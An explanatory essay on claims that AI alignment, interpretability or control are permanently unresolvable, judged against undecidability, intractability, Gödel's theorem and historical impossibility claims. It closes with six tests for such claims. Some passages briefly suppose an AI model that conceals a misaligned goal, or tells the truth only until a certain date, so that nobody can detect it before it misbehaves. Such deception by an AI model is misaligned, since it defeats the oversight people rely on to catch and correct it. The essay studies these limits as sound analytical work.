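# Claims that AI alignment, interpretability or control can never be settled, and how to judge them

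## What is claimed, and the concepts needed to judge it

Some philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists argue that nobody will ever answer certain questions about artificial intelligence (AI): whether a system is safe, what it values, how it works inside, or whether people can keep it under control. Such a conclusion is an unresolvability claim. It is stronger than saying that a question is hard or that present methods fail, because it covers every person and every future method.

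Practical decisions depend on whether these claims are true. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, wants AI development to stop until someone solves the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems act as people intend. If the problem has no solution, the stop would never end. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, quotes the institute's position and objects that waiting for a solution that may never come delays measures societies already need. A mistaken claim of impossibility would also do damage, by turning researchers away from work that could succeed.

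Recent examples come from several disciplines. In a Scientific American opinion piece, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan calls AI alignment "a fool's errand". Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, state that "perfect alignment of agentic AI systems is mathematically unattainable". Agentic systems are those that act on their own towards a goal. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, describes verifiably safe AGI as "not an engineering target deferred by current limitations, but a structural tension". AGI usually means a machine with roughly the breadth of human ability, but Gumbau Mezquita uses the term for a system that can carry out any computation and can rewrite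 itself without limit.

Two of these three statements contain a qualifying word. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues rule out *perfect* alignment, and Gumbau Mezquita rules out AGI that is *verifiably* safe. An imperfectly aligned system might still be safe enough to use, and a system might be safe even if nobody has verified it. Public accounts of a result tend to mention such conditions late. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) opens with the claim that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible, and only later adds that the result concerns systems powerful enough to count as AGI.

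### Alignment, interpretability and controllability

An AI system is aligned if it acts on the intentions or values it is meant to serve. Writers who prove theorems about alignment replace this loose idea with exact definitions, which differ. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, assume a "judge function", a program that takes an input and the system's output and returns true or false. A system is aligned if the judge function returns true for every input. Gumbau Mezquita defines an alignment property as a set of permitted behaviours, where a behaviour is the whole mathematical function that a program computes. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), which extends a theorem of Kurt Gödel to AI, treats a system as aligned if it processes acceptable prompts and blocks undesirable ones. This definition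 does not cover how well the system serves anybody once it has accepted a prompt. A proof about one of these properties does not automatically apply to the others, or to alignment as a newspaper reader understands it.

The judge function also illustrates the distinction between outer and inner alignment, which recurs in this literature. Outer alignment means writing down a goal that captures what people want, and inner alignment means making sure that the trained system pursues that goal as written. Melo and colleagues assume that the outer task is complete and prove their result about the inner one. Arguments about the vagueness of human values concern the outer task, and a theorem about programs has no bearing on them.

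Interpretability is the study of how a trained network computes its outputs, in terms a person can follow. An AI system is controllable if people can direct, correct or stop it, now and after it changes. Alignment, interpretability and control don't always go together in practice. An operator may be able to switch off a system that nobody understands, and a system could serve its users faithfully without anyone understanding how. So an argument that nobody can fully explain a neural network needs further premises to show that nobody can control it.

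### Five meanings of "unanswerable"

A question may be open only because nobody has solved it yet. For example, someone who can't find their car keys today may find them tomorrow with a better search. Arguments that something is permanently impossible sometimes show only that nobody has managed it yet. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argued that AGI is impossible because nobody can perfectly model or emulate the human neurocognitive system. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replied that they had shown only a practical impossibility, relative to current mathematical techniques, and not a logical one.

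*Undecidable* is a technical term for a yes-or-no question about infinitely many cases that no single procedure can always answer correctly. One example is whether a computer program will eventually finish or hang forever. A good engineer can often tell for a particular program, but nobody can write a tool that gives the correct answer for every possible program. Undecidability applies only to the whole set of cases, because the answer for any one program is either "yes" or "no", and a procedure that just printed the right one would be correct in that case.

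A question is *intractable* when it can be answered in principle, but the computation required in the worst case grows impractically fast as the problem gets larger. For example, a host might need to seat thirty wedding guests at five tables so that no two enemies share a table. There are about 10²¹ ways to assign the guests, far too many to try one by one. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, including the seating problem. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, but the label describes the worst cases, and many practical cases are easy.

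Ordinary neural networks are another example. A network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers always finishes, and its input has a fixed length of *L* bits. Melo and colleagues point out that one could therefore run the judge function on all 2^*L* possible inputs and learn for certain whether the network is aligned. But an input of 300 bits, which is fewer than forty characters of plain text, would already require about 10⁹⁰ runs, so the method is useless in practice even though the question is decidable. Gumbau Mezquita treats the two obstacles separately in his proofs but calls both "unverifiability", so a reader has to check at each step which one he means.

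A question is *underdetermined* by the evidence when rival hypotheses predict exactly the same observations. Someone who looks at a clock only at noon, and always finds it showing twelve, cannot tell whether it is running or has stopped. Looking at one o'clock would settle it. A question underdetermined by one kind of evidence may or may not be settled by another kind. Arvan's argument is of this type, with an AI system that tells the truth only until a certain date in place of the stopped clock.

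A question is *ill-posed* if it has no single answer until someone makes a further choice. For example, if one flat is cheaper and another is closer to work, more measuring will not show which is better. The tenant has to decide how much an hour of travel is worth, and then the question may be easy. Großmann's first objection to alignment amounts to calling it ill-posed: human values differ between people, conflict with one another and change over time, so "aligned with human values" does not yet name a definite target.

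His second objection, that alignment is unsolvable even with a definite target, draws on the other meanings. Großmann lists results that range from the NP-complete (checking simple properties of a common type of neural network) to the undecidable (checking properties of programs in general). These obstacles are distinct and call for different responses. An intractable problem may still be solvable in the cases that arise in practice, undecidability disappears when the family of programs is narrow enough, and an ill-posed question needs a decision. Großmann limits his own claim, writing, "We do not argue that every alignment problem is unsolvable."

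### The halting problem, Rice's theorem and Gödel's theorem

The mathematical arguments rely mainly on three results from twentieth-century logic. The first is that the halting problem is unsolvable, which means that no procedure can take any program and any input and always determine correctly whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. The proof goes back to Alan Turing's 1936 paper, although the name "halting problem" came later.

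Suppose someone has written a perfect halting checker. An opponent can then write a program, called Contrary, that contains the checker and a copy of Contrary's own text. Contrary runs the checker on that text. If the verdict is "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the verdict is "runs forever", Contrary stops at once. The checker is wrong in both cases, so nobody can write a perfect halting checker. Melo and colleagues compare the checker to a librarian's catalogue that states, for every book, whether it will have a sequel. The catalogue is wrong about an author who looks up her own book and then does the opposite.

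Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem is that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given non-trivial property. A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. The theorem covers only what programs compute, not how they are written. For instance, it is easy to check whether a program's description has at most 100 states, to take Gumbau Mezquita's example.

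The proof is a reduction, which turns any case of the halting problem into a case of the new problem and so shows that the new problem is at least as hard. Suppose someone has a perfect detector of programs that compute squares. To find out whether program *A* stops on input *i*, they could write a program *T* that takes a number *n*, runs *A* on *i*, discards the result and returns *n* × *n*. *T* computes squares if *A* stops on *i*, and never returns anything if *A* runs forever. Checking *T* with the detector would therefore show whether *A* stops on *i*. Because this works for any program and input, the detector would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. The same construction works for programs that compute square roots or payrolls and, according to Gumbau Mezquita and to Melo and colleagues, for safe behaviour.

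Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, is that any consistent formal system capable of a certain amount of elementary arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference for which a machine could check whether any given text is a valid proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

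Gödel's theorem concerns only what is provable in a particular system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* describes it as a common misunderstanding to think the theorem shows that some truths can never be proved in any system. A statement that one system cannot prove is provable in another, such as one that adopts it as an axiom. However, any stronger system of this kind also has unprovable statements, and some arithmetical truths cannot be proved from the standard axioms of set theory, which suffice for all ordinary mathematics. To prove those truths, mathematicians would need principles that they do not currently regard as beyond question.

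The theorem also does not apply to every mathematical theory. Some theories are complete, meaning that they settle every statement in their language. Examples are whole-number arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, elementary Euclidean geometry, and the elementary arithmetic of the real numbers with both addition and multiplication. Anyone applying Gödel's theorem to an AI system therefore has to show that reasoning about its safety requires whole-number arithmetic with both addition and multiplication, and that the safety statement of interest is among the unprovable ones. The theorem guarantees that some statements are unprovable, but it does not establish whether most of the statements engineers care about are among them.

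### A survey of impossibility results

*Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey by Mario Brcic and Roman Yampolskiy published in final form in 2023, sorts theorems and arguments of this kind into five groups by mechanism. Deduction covers results that derive a contradiction, as the halting proof does. Indistinguishability covers situations that look identical to the observer. Induction covers the step from a finite number of examples to unseen cases. Trade-offs arise where several desirable conditions cannot all hold at once, and intractability concerns the resources needed to solve a problem. The first and last groups correspond to the undecidable and the intractable. Indistinguishability and induction are close to underdetermination. A trade-off produces something like an ill-posed question, because somebody has to choose which condition to give up.

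The material in the survey is not all equally well established. The proofs of Gödel's theorem, the undecidability of halting and Kenneth Arrow's theorem on combining voters' rankings are beyond dispute. Brcic and Yampolskiy add their own theorem on the unfairness of explanations, which they place under induction. Results about advanced AI usually combine an established theorem with premises that are argued for but not proved, such as that the AI is a program of the relevant sort or that "safe" names a property of the relevant sort. Yampolskiy's 2017 notion of unverifiability is also argued for rather than proved. Gumbau Mezquita describes it as introduced "broadly and informally" and presents his own work as an attempt to make it precise.

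Brcic and Yampolskiy report that some of the theorems they examined are too specific, or rest on implicit assumptions that limit their application. They conclude that the deductive group of results rules out 100-per-cent guarantees of security, which is a narrower claim than the survey's title might suggest.

### Four claims that writers often run together

"Alignment is impossible" can mean that no aligned AI can exist, that nobody can build one on purpose, that nobody can recognise one, or that nobody can guarantee one. The first claim implies the other three, but they don't imply it. For example, honest witnesses exist even though courts have no infallible test for honesty.

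Rice's theorem cannot support the claim that no aligned system can exist. The theorem applies only to non-trivial properties, meaning those that some programs have and others lack, so applying it to alignment assumes that at least one program is aligned. Melo and colleagues give as examples a program that halts immediately and one that prints only approved statements. Neither program can do much, so it may still be true that no *capable* system can be aligned, but showing this would require an argument about capability, which Rice's theorem does not provide.

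Melo and colleagues use the same mathematics that others cite for impossibility to argue that an aligned system can be built deliberately. A designer can start from components that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it. This yields an infinite family of systems, each with a proof that it has the property. The designer can also apply the judge function to the outputs of any model that is certain to halt, and replace each output it rejects with a harmless one. Both methods need a judge function that captures what people want, which Melo and colleagues consider the main practical difficulty. Their construction therefore answers the claim that the theorems forbid deliberate design, but it doesn't show that anyone can carry it out for a system as open-ended as a chatbot.

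Undecidability applies most directly to recognising aligned programs. No procedure can correctly sort all possible programs into aligned and misaligned, but a procedure could still recognise many aligned programs, including all those that come with a valid proof of alignment. Nor does the limit on recognition show that aligned models cannot be built, since a model might have good goals that nobody can confirm. Some arguments overlook this distinction. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues move from the undecidability of controlling agents to the unattainability of perfect alignment. Arvan argues that researchers cannot know whether a model has learned a misaligned goal until it misbehaves, and concludes that aligned models "can never be achieved".

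The claim about guarantees is the most modest and best supported of the four, and it is the one the more careful authors defend. Gumbau Mezquita allows that one can verify a fixed, finite system at a single instant, though the resources required may be prohibitive. He denies that any algorithm can extend that verification to whatever the system next changes itself into. Großmann denies that anyone can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions of use. One may object that bridges and aircraft have no absolute guarantees either, and that a low enough failure rate will do. Großmann replies that scale changes what counts as low. A system that fails once in ten million uses will fail about a hundred times in a billion, and a failure that copies itself or spreads to other systems may cause others.

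## Earlier declarations that a question could never be answered

Claims that a question can never be answered are much older than AI, and some have since turned out right or wrong. The best-known one that turned out wrong was about the stars.

### Comte and the composition of the stars

In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte declared in *Cours de philosophie positive* that astronomers might determine the shapes, distances, sizes and motions of the heavenly bodies, but could never study their chemical composition by any means. He reasoned that people can perceive stars only by sight, so they can answer a question about stars only if it can be reduced to visual observation. Sight lets an astronomer measure angles and count elapsed time, which is enough for geometry and mechanics but not, Comte thought, for chemistry. He also ruled out knowledge of the stars' average temperatures, though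 he granted that some readers would find this too strict.

Comte was more careful than his reputation suggests. He admitted that anyone who tries to fix the limits of knowledge exactly will almost certainly put them too near or too far. He proposed that astronomers should expect to answer a question sooner or later if it clearly depends only on visual observation, give it up if it clearly requires some other means, and suspend judgement if neither is clear. He expected astronomers to measure the distances of some stars before long, and Friedrich Bessel published the first reliable measurement in 1838.

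Evidence against Comte's claim about chemistry was already in print. Joseph Fraunhofer had studied the dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight and found that Sirius and Betelgeuse have different patterns of lines. *Auguste Comte's Blunder* (Hearnshaw, 2010) concludes that Comte had evidently not read this work. In 1859 the physicist Gustav Kirchhoff matched two of Fraunhofer's lines with the light of glowing sodium and inferred that the Sun contains sodium.

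The general method came a year later. In *Chemical Analysis by Observation of Spectra*, Kirchhoff and Bunsen reported that each metal they heated in a flame gave off bright lines at the same places in the spectrum, whether they used its chloride, bromide, oxide or another compound, and even in flames of very different temperatures. Kirchhoff had also shown that a glowing gas produces dark lines in those same places when it is in front of a strong enough source of light with a continuous spectrum. A chemist could therefore identify elements in the Sun's atmosphere by matching dark lines in sunlight to bright lines seen in the laboratory. Kirchhoff and Bunsen wrote that the same technique would work for the bright stars.

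By 1863 Kirchhoff had found iron, calcium, magnesium, nickel and chromium in the Sun, as well as sodium. In 1864 William Huggins and William Miller reported nine elements in the star Aldebaran, although they had misidentified the lines of four. Measuring how much of each element a star contains took far longer, because it required atomic theory and a theory of how stellar atmospheres absorb light. In 1925 Cecilia Payne estimated the relative amounts of eighteen elements and found that hydrogen and helium dominate, a result she doubted. Hearnshaw estimates that it took about a century in all to get reliable measurements of these amounts.

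Comte's premise about sight was roughly right. Spectroscopy is itself a form of visual observation, according to the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, though an instrument usually does the recording. He was wrong, though, to assume that light carries no information about chemistry. His only argument for this was that scientific observation just refines and extends ordinary looking, so by his own rule he should have suspended judgement.

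### Squaring the circle and trisecting the angle

In 1775 the French Royal Academy of Sciences resolved to stop examining proposals for squaring the circle, trisecting the angle, doubling the cube and building perpetual motion machines. *The Banning of Circle Squaring by the French Royal Academy* (Jacob, 2005) examines the history of the decision on circle squaring. The Academy was right about all four, but nobody had yet proved that the three geometrical problems were impossible. It was acting on long experience of bad submissions, not proof, and its decision was a sensible use of its members' time.

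Squaring a circle means constructing a square of exactly the same area, using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge, in a finite number of steps. A circle of radius 1 has area π, so the square needs a side of length √π. Each step of a construction finds a point where two lines, two circles, or a line and a circle meet, which requires solving at most a quadratic equation. Every length that can be constructed from a unit length can therefore be calculated from the number 1 using only addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots.

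All constructible numbers are algebraic, meaning that they solve some polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. For instance, √2 solves *x*² − 2 = 0. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that π solves no such equation. √π therefore cannot be constructed, because if it could, its square, π, would be algebraic. Johann Lambert had proved in the 1760s that π is not a fraction, but that did not rule out a construction, because √2 is not a fraction either and it can be constructed as the diagonal of a unit square.

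Pierre Wantzel had dealt with the angle in 1837. He proved that no procedure with the same two tools divides *every* angle into three equal parts. A single counterexample suffices, and 60° is one. Trisecting it would mean constructing an angle of 20°, and hence the length *x* = cos 20°. The identity cos 3θ = 4cos³θ − 3cos θ, with θ = 20°, gives the equation

8*x*³ − 6*x* − 1 = 0.

This cubic does not factor into simpler equations with rational coefficients, so the simplest equation for any of its solutions has degree three. Repeated square roots yield only numbers whose simplest equation has a degree that is a power of two, so they cannot produce these solutions. Some other angles are easy to trisect, such as a right angle, because a compass and straightedge can readily construct 30°.

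Adding two marks to the ruler removes the obstacle, by a method credited to Archimedes. The geometer draws a circle of radius *r* around the corner *O* of the angle, so that the arms cut the circle at *A* and *B*, and extends the line *BO* beyond the far side of the circle. The geometer then marks two points on the ruler a distance *r* apart and slides it until it passes through *A* with one mark on the circle, at *C*, and the other on the extended line, at *D*. The angle at *D* is exactly a third of the original.

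The lengths *DC*, *CO* and *OA* all equal *r*, so the triangles *DCO* and *COA* each have two equal angles. If the angle at *D* is β, then the angle *COD* is also β, so the angles *OCA* and *OAC* are both 2β. The original angle is the exterior angle of the triangle *OAD*, so it equals β + 2β = 3β.

Trisecting an angle with a marked ruler does not contradict Wantzel's theorem, because sliding a marked ruler into place is not one of the steps he considered. Lindemann's theorem has similar limits. Greek geometers squared the circle with a special curve, the quadratrix. For practical purposes, a draughtsman can draw a square of nearly the right area by using 355/113 for π, which is off by less than three parts in ten million.

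### Perpetual motion

A perpetual motion machine of the first kind would do work forever without taking in energy. The conservation of energy, which physicists established in the 1840s, rules it out. A machine of the second kind would run in a cycle and do nothing except draw heat from one source, such as the sea, and turn all of it into work. That would conserve energy but violate the second law of thermodynamics, which dates from about 1850.

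The prohibition on perpetual motion machines allows motion that merely continues. An electric current in a superconducting ring can flow for years without measurable loss, provided nobody extracts work from it. The prohibition applies to the total energy entering and leaving a machine, so a machine can look like an exception to anyone who overlooks an input. In the 1760s, the London jeweller James Cox built a clock that seemed to wind itself but drew its energy from changes in atmospheric pressure.

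The case against perpetual motion differs from the geometric cases because it rests on physical laws, which experiment could in principle refute, rather than on a proof from axioms like Lindemann's that π is transcendental. The evidence for conservation of energy still goes well beyond the failure of inventors, since the law also correctly predicts the behaviour of engines, chemical reactions and atomic nuclei. The second law of thermodynamics is statistical, and brief fluctuations against it do occur in microscopic systems, but they give no way to build a perpetual motion machine. Remmelt Ellen, who argues that nobody can keep advanced AI safe indefinitely, has compared the attempt to building such a machine. The comparison would hold only if a similarly well-established law ruled out keeping AI safe.

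### Von Neumann's proof against hidden variables

A mathematical proof can also mislead its readers about what is impossible. Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probability of a measurement's result. Some physicists hoped that particles have further properties, called hidden variables, that fix each result in advance. The probabilities would then reflect ignorance, as they do for a shuffled pack of cards. In his 1932 book on the foundations of quantum mechanics, the mathematician John von Neumann gave a proof that seemed to rule out hidden variables, and many physicists considered the question closed.

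The argument is easiest to follow for the spin of an electron, which always measures +1 or −1 in suitable units, whichever direction the experimenter chooses. Let *A* be the spin along one axis and *B* the spin along a perpendicular axis. Quantum mechanics also defines the quantity *A* + *B*, which an experimenter measures by turning the apparatus to the direction halfway between the axes and multiplying the reading by √2. The result is therefore always +√2 or −√2. Over many electrons prepared in the same way, the average of *A* + *B* equals the average of *A* plus the average of *B*.

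Von Neumann assumed that averages add in this way for every possible collection of electrons, including one in which hidden variables fix all the results. Every electron in such a collection gives the same result for a given measurement, so the average is that result. The value of *A* + *B* would then have to be the value of *A* plus the value of *B*, which can only be −2, 0 or 2. But measuring *A* + *B* never gives any of these numbers, so hidden variables are impossible if the assumption holds.

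Grete Hermann, a German mathematician and philosopher, objected to the assumption in 1935. No experimenter can measure *A* and *B* together on one electron, so there is no independent reason to expect their values to add up to the value of *A* + *B*. Quantum mechanics guarantees that the averages it predicts add up this way. Hermann argued that extending the rule to collections sorted by hidden variables assumes what the proof was supposed to establish. Her essay appeared in a philosophical series that few physicists read, and it had little effect.

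In 1952 David Bohm published a hidden-variable theory that reproduces the predictions of quantum mechanics, developing an idea that Louis de Broglie had presented in 1927. Bohm's theory showed that the general impossibility claim was false, but not which step of the proof had failed. John Bell identified that step in a 1966 paper. He pointed out that the three measurements require three different settings of the apparatus, so their individual results need not add up even though their averages do. He also constructed a simple hidden-variable model for spin that violates von Neumann's assumption and still gives the right statistics.

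Historians and physicists still dispute how much of this was von Neumann's own error. Jeffrey Bub argued in 2010 that von Neumann had meant to prove only the narrower, true claim that hidden variables cannot be values that the standard quantum quantities already have before anyone measures them. Bohm's theory does not contradict this, because most measurements in it do not reveal a pre-existing value. Dennis Dieks defended a similar reading in 2017. N. David Mermin and Rüdiger Schack replied in 2018, in *Homer Nodded*, that Hermann and Bell had understood the argument correctly and that it contains a gap. On either reading, the mathematics is valid but does not support the broad conclusion that physicists drew from it for decades.

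Bell proved a narrower limit in 1964. No hidden-variable theory can match all the predictions of quantum mechanics if the result at one place never depends on the choice of measurement at a distant one, and if experimenters can choose their measurements independently of the hidden variables. Experiments have since agreed with quantum mechanics. Bohm's theory avoids this limit because it allows distant events to influence one another. Bell's theorem has lasted partly because it states which assumptions a theory would have to drop to avoid the conclusion.

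### Consciousness and the "ignorabimus"

Some of these declarations have been neither refuted nor proved. In 1872 the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond told a congress of German scientists and physicians that science would never explain the ultimate nature of matter or the origin of consciousness. He summed this up as *ignoramus et ignorabimus*, "we do not know and we will not know". He argued that a mind that knew the position and motion of every atom in a brain could predict everything the body would do, but still could not explain why some of the atoms' motions come with pain or the smell of a rose.

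In 1880 Emil du Bois-Reymond extended his list to seven "world riddles". He thought three were permanently beyond science: the nature of matter and force, the origin of motion, and the origin of simple sensations. He considered three others difficult but not hopeless: the origin of life, the apparent purposefulness of nature, and the origin of thought and language. He left the seventh, freedom of the will, undecided. In the same lecture he softened his watchword to *dubitemus*, "let us doubt". Critics such as the zoologist Ernst Haeckel had accused him of arrogance disguised as modesty.

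Physicists have since learned a great deal about matter, from electrons to quarks, but it is hard to say whether any of it counts against du Bois-Reymond. He was too pessimistic if he meant what matter is made of. If he meant what matter is in itself, apart from anything it does, no experiment could even in principle contradict him, but only because there is no agreed standard for an answer. The riddle about sensation is easier to state and is still open.

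The philosopher Colin McGinn gave a modern version of the claim that humans can never explain consciousness in his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* He believes that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness but that humans cannot grasp it, much as a rat cannot grasp number theory. He calls this condition cognitive closure. He argues that people cannot find the link between the brain and experience through introspection, which shows them only their experiences, or through perception, which shows them only the brain. In his view, theory cannot supply the link either, because scientists introduce new concepts only to explain what they perceive, and they never need to mention consciousness to explain a perceived brain.

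McGinn's claim applies only to human minds, and he allows that a different kind of mind might find the explanation obvious. The step about theory is the weakest, because physicists already use concepts, such as quantum fields, that resemble nothing anyone has perceived, and nobody has shown that a theory of consciousness could not begin from people's reports of their experiences together with measurements of their brains. Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with animals because a rat cannot understand the questions of number theory, whereas people do understand the question about consciousness. McGinn could reply that people may understand a question without being able to answer it. Neither side can derive its conclusion from a theory of which concepts a human mind can form, because there is no accepted theory of that kind.

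### Hilbert's opposite error

The German mathematician David Hilbert rejected the ignorabimus entirely. In 1900 he told the congress of mathematicians in Paris that there is no ignorabimus in mathematics, and on 8 September 1930 he ended an address in Königsberg with the words "We must know – we will know." In the same address, he said that Comte had failed to find an unsolvable problem because there are none.

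One day earlier, at another meeting in the same city, Kurt Gödel had announced the first of his incompleteness theorems. Hilbert had hoped for a formal system that would settle every mathematical question, and the first theorem showed that this was impossible even for arithmetic alone. Hilbert had also hoped for an elementary proof that the system was free of contradiction. Gödel's second theorem, that a consistent formal system containing enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, ended that hope in the form most people understood it.

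Two of the problems Hilbert set in 1900 also led to proofs of impossibility. His tenth problem asked for a procedure to determine whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has whole-number solutions. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such procedure exists. Hilbert's first problem, the continuum hypothesis, asks whether there is an infinity larger than that of the whole numbers but smaller than that of the real numbers. By 1963 Gödel and Paul Cohen had shown between them that the standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor disprove it.

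These results do not establish the ignorabimus either. Mathematicians might come to accept a new axiom that settles the continuum hypothesis. But the results do show that Comte's mistake and a long run of successes in mathematics were not enough to conclude that no barrier could exist. Neither Hilbert, who claimed that every problem has a solution, nor du Bois-Reymond, who claimed that three of his riddles have none, had proof.

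### What long failure shows

Many people who doubt that a problem can be solved point to how long it has gone unsolved. Two famous long-open problems in mathematics were settled in 2026, one by a proof and the other by a refutation.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, a square grid gives about 2*n*, and a rescaled grid gives slightly more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, meaning that the maximum grows no faster than *n*^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as *n* increases. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved this conjecture. For infinitely many *n*, the model's construction gives at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs for a fixed δ above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014.

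The combinatorialist Noga Alon thought it fair to say that every mathematician in the field had considered the problem. Researchers had also found evidence for the conjecture by proving that it holds, in a certain sense, for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane. The refutation used algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics. According to OpenAI, number theorists already knew the main ideas well but had not expected them to matter for plane geometry.

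The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the claim that all the important zeros of the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers, lie on a single line. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had tried and failed to prove it, but had raised the known minimum proportion of zeros on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* had an accurate headline, and added that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a complete proof. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*.

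The proof consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Within a day, volunteers confirmed that the code proves the right statement and that several independent checking programs accept it (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Alpöge has said he does not yet understand all of the proof's arguments. A question can therefore be settled before anyone can explain the answer, which matters for any claim that people must understand a system before they can prove something about it.

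Few experts had expected this. In the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says he never expected to see even a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, proved in his lifetime. OpenAI had announced a proof of it in October. Keating found that the proof relied on many ideas people had toyed with but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine.

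A long record of failure is still evidence that a task is impossible, but its strength depends much less on the number of years than on how likely the attempts were to succeed if the task was possible. Suppose someone begins by thinking a task equally likely to be possible or impossible. If it is impossible, every attempt so far must have failed. If a possible task of this difficulty had an 80 per cent chance of remaining undone until now, the failures raise the probability of impossibility from 50 to only about 56 per cent. If that chance was only 5 per cent, they raise it to about 95 per cent.

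Repeated failures are also weaker evidence that a question is unanswerable when the attempts resemble one another. Ten independent attempts, each with a one-in-five chance of success, would all fail only about 11 per cent of the time. But if all ten use the same unsuitable method, their failure provides little more information than a single failure would. Most geometers who worked on the unit distance problem had similar training and tools, so their eighty years of failure was stronger evidence about those tools than about the problem.

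People tried and failed to square the circle for over two thousand years, far longer than anyone has worked on the Riemann hypothesis. The task was impossible, but only Lindemann's theorem established that. However long the failures continued, they could not have shown whether the problem was impossible or just needed a better idea.

### Why the record gives no success rate

The fraction of remembered declarations that turned out to be wrong is not a reliable guide to claims about AI, because the cases people remember are not a fair sample. Hearnshaw notes that astronomers have repeatedly quoted Comte's passage, often to ridicule it. A cautious philosopher who wrongly doubted something minor, or rightly doubted it without giving a proof, would have left no such story. Correct impossibility results also tend to be overlooked, because they become textbook theorems and few people think of them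 as bold predictions that came true.

One successful measurement was enough to refute Comte, but a correct declaration can be confirmed only by a proof or a well-tested law. Until somebody finds one, the declaration remains in dispute, alongside others that will eventually be refuted. McGinn may be right, and a count of settled cases would still leave him out. There is also no natural way to count the total, since the theorem on trisection could count as one case or as infinitely many, one for each angle that cannot be trisected with compass and straightedge.

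Hilbert generalised too far from a single memorable case, that of Comte. A pessimist could make the same mistake with a list of failed perpetual motion machines. The history can show where particular arguments failed and why others did not.

### What separated the declarations that held from those that fell

Confidence, reputation and patience did not distinguish the correct declarations from the mistaken ones. Von Neumann was wrong despite being one of the ablest mathematicians of his century, while the Academy was right about squaring the circle even though it could not prove it.

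Lindemann and Wantzel could list every move that their tools allow. Any new construction would still be a sequence of those moves, so they could reason about all future constructions at once. The physicists who ruled out perpetual motion had a law that applies to every machine, whatever its design. Comte limited astronomers to what they could see, but he had no account of all that sight could reveal, and the discovery that refuted him came through sight. Du Bois-Reymond and McGinn are in a weaker position still, since nobody can yet say what a human mind can explain in the way that Wantzel could say what a compass can draw.

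Von Neumann's algebra is correct, so a reader could easily miss the problem with his proof. It assumes a rule for adding averages that is true of quantum mechanics, but the hidden-variable theories he seemed to exclude had no reason to obey that rule for individual results. A proof settles only questions about things that satisfy its assumptions, and most physicists took more than thirty years to check whether hidden-variable theories did.

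The declarations that held were also narrow. Wantzel showed that no exact method using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge can trisect every angle, but any angle can be trisected with a marked ruler. Comte, by contrast, ruled out knowledge of the stars' chemistry "by any means", which included instruments that nobody had yet built.

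## Six tests for a claim of permanent unresolvability

The declarations that held up differed from those that proved wrong in ways a reader could have checked at the time. The table lists six tests based on these differences, in the order to apply them. Question and scope come first because nobody can check the proof of a claim without knowing what the claim covers.

| Test | Question | A claim passes if | The usual failure |
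|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed question | Would people recognise an answer if they had one? | its author states in advance what would count as an answer | the standard rises whenever someone meets it |
| Scope | Does the claim concern all systems, some system, or the one people choose to build? | the conclusion covers no more than the argument does | a result about all systems taken together becomes a verdict on each one |
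| Derivation | Does the conclusion follow from stated premises? | a reader can trace every step back to a stated premise | a premise stays hidden, or a key word changes its meaning |
| Fit | Do the premises hold of real systems, and of all the evidence available? | each premise has support of its own | the premises describe an idealised system, or leave out a source of evidence |
| Slack | Does the result survive if near-certainty or a restricted class of systems is enough? | the obstacle remains at the tolerance people actually need | the result rules out only perfection |
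| Permanence | Does the obstacle lie in logic or physics, or in present tools and minds? | the obstacle would bind any future method | the author projects today's limits into the future |

An argument that fails a test may still have a true conclusion, as the French Academy's view of circle squaring did. The failure means only that the argument has not established its conclusion for everyone and for all time. Often the argument still supports a narrower conclusion, which can be very important.

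### Fixed question

People can be ignorant of an answer only if it exists. In *The Reach of Ignorance* (2009), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher reasons that a meaningful question has an answer, so people who cannot give it are missing a fact. But some questions seem permanently closed only because they have no answer. Thomas Raleigh, in *What can we know about unanswerable questions?*, mentions the speed of the Earth through the luminiferous ether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Nobody will ever find out that speed, because the ether does not exist.

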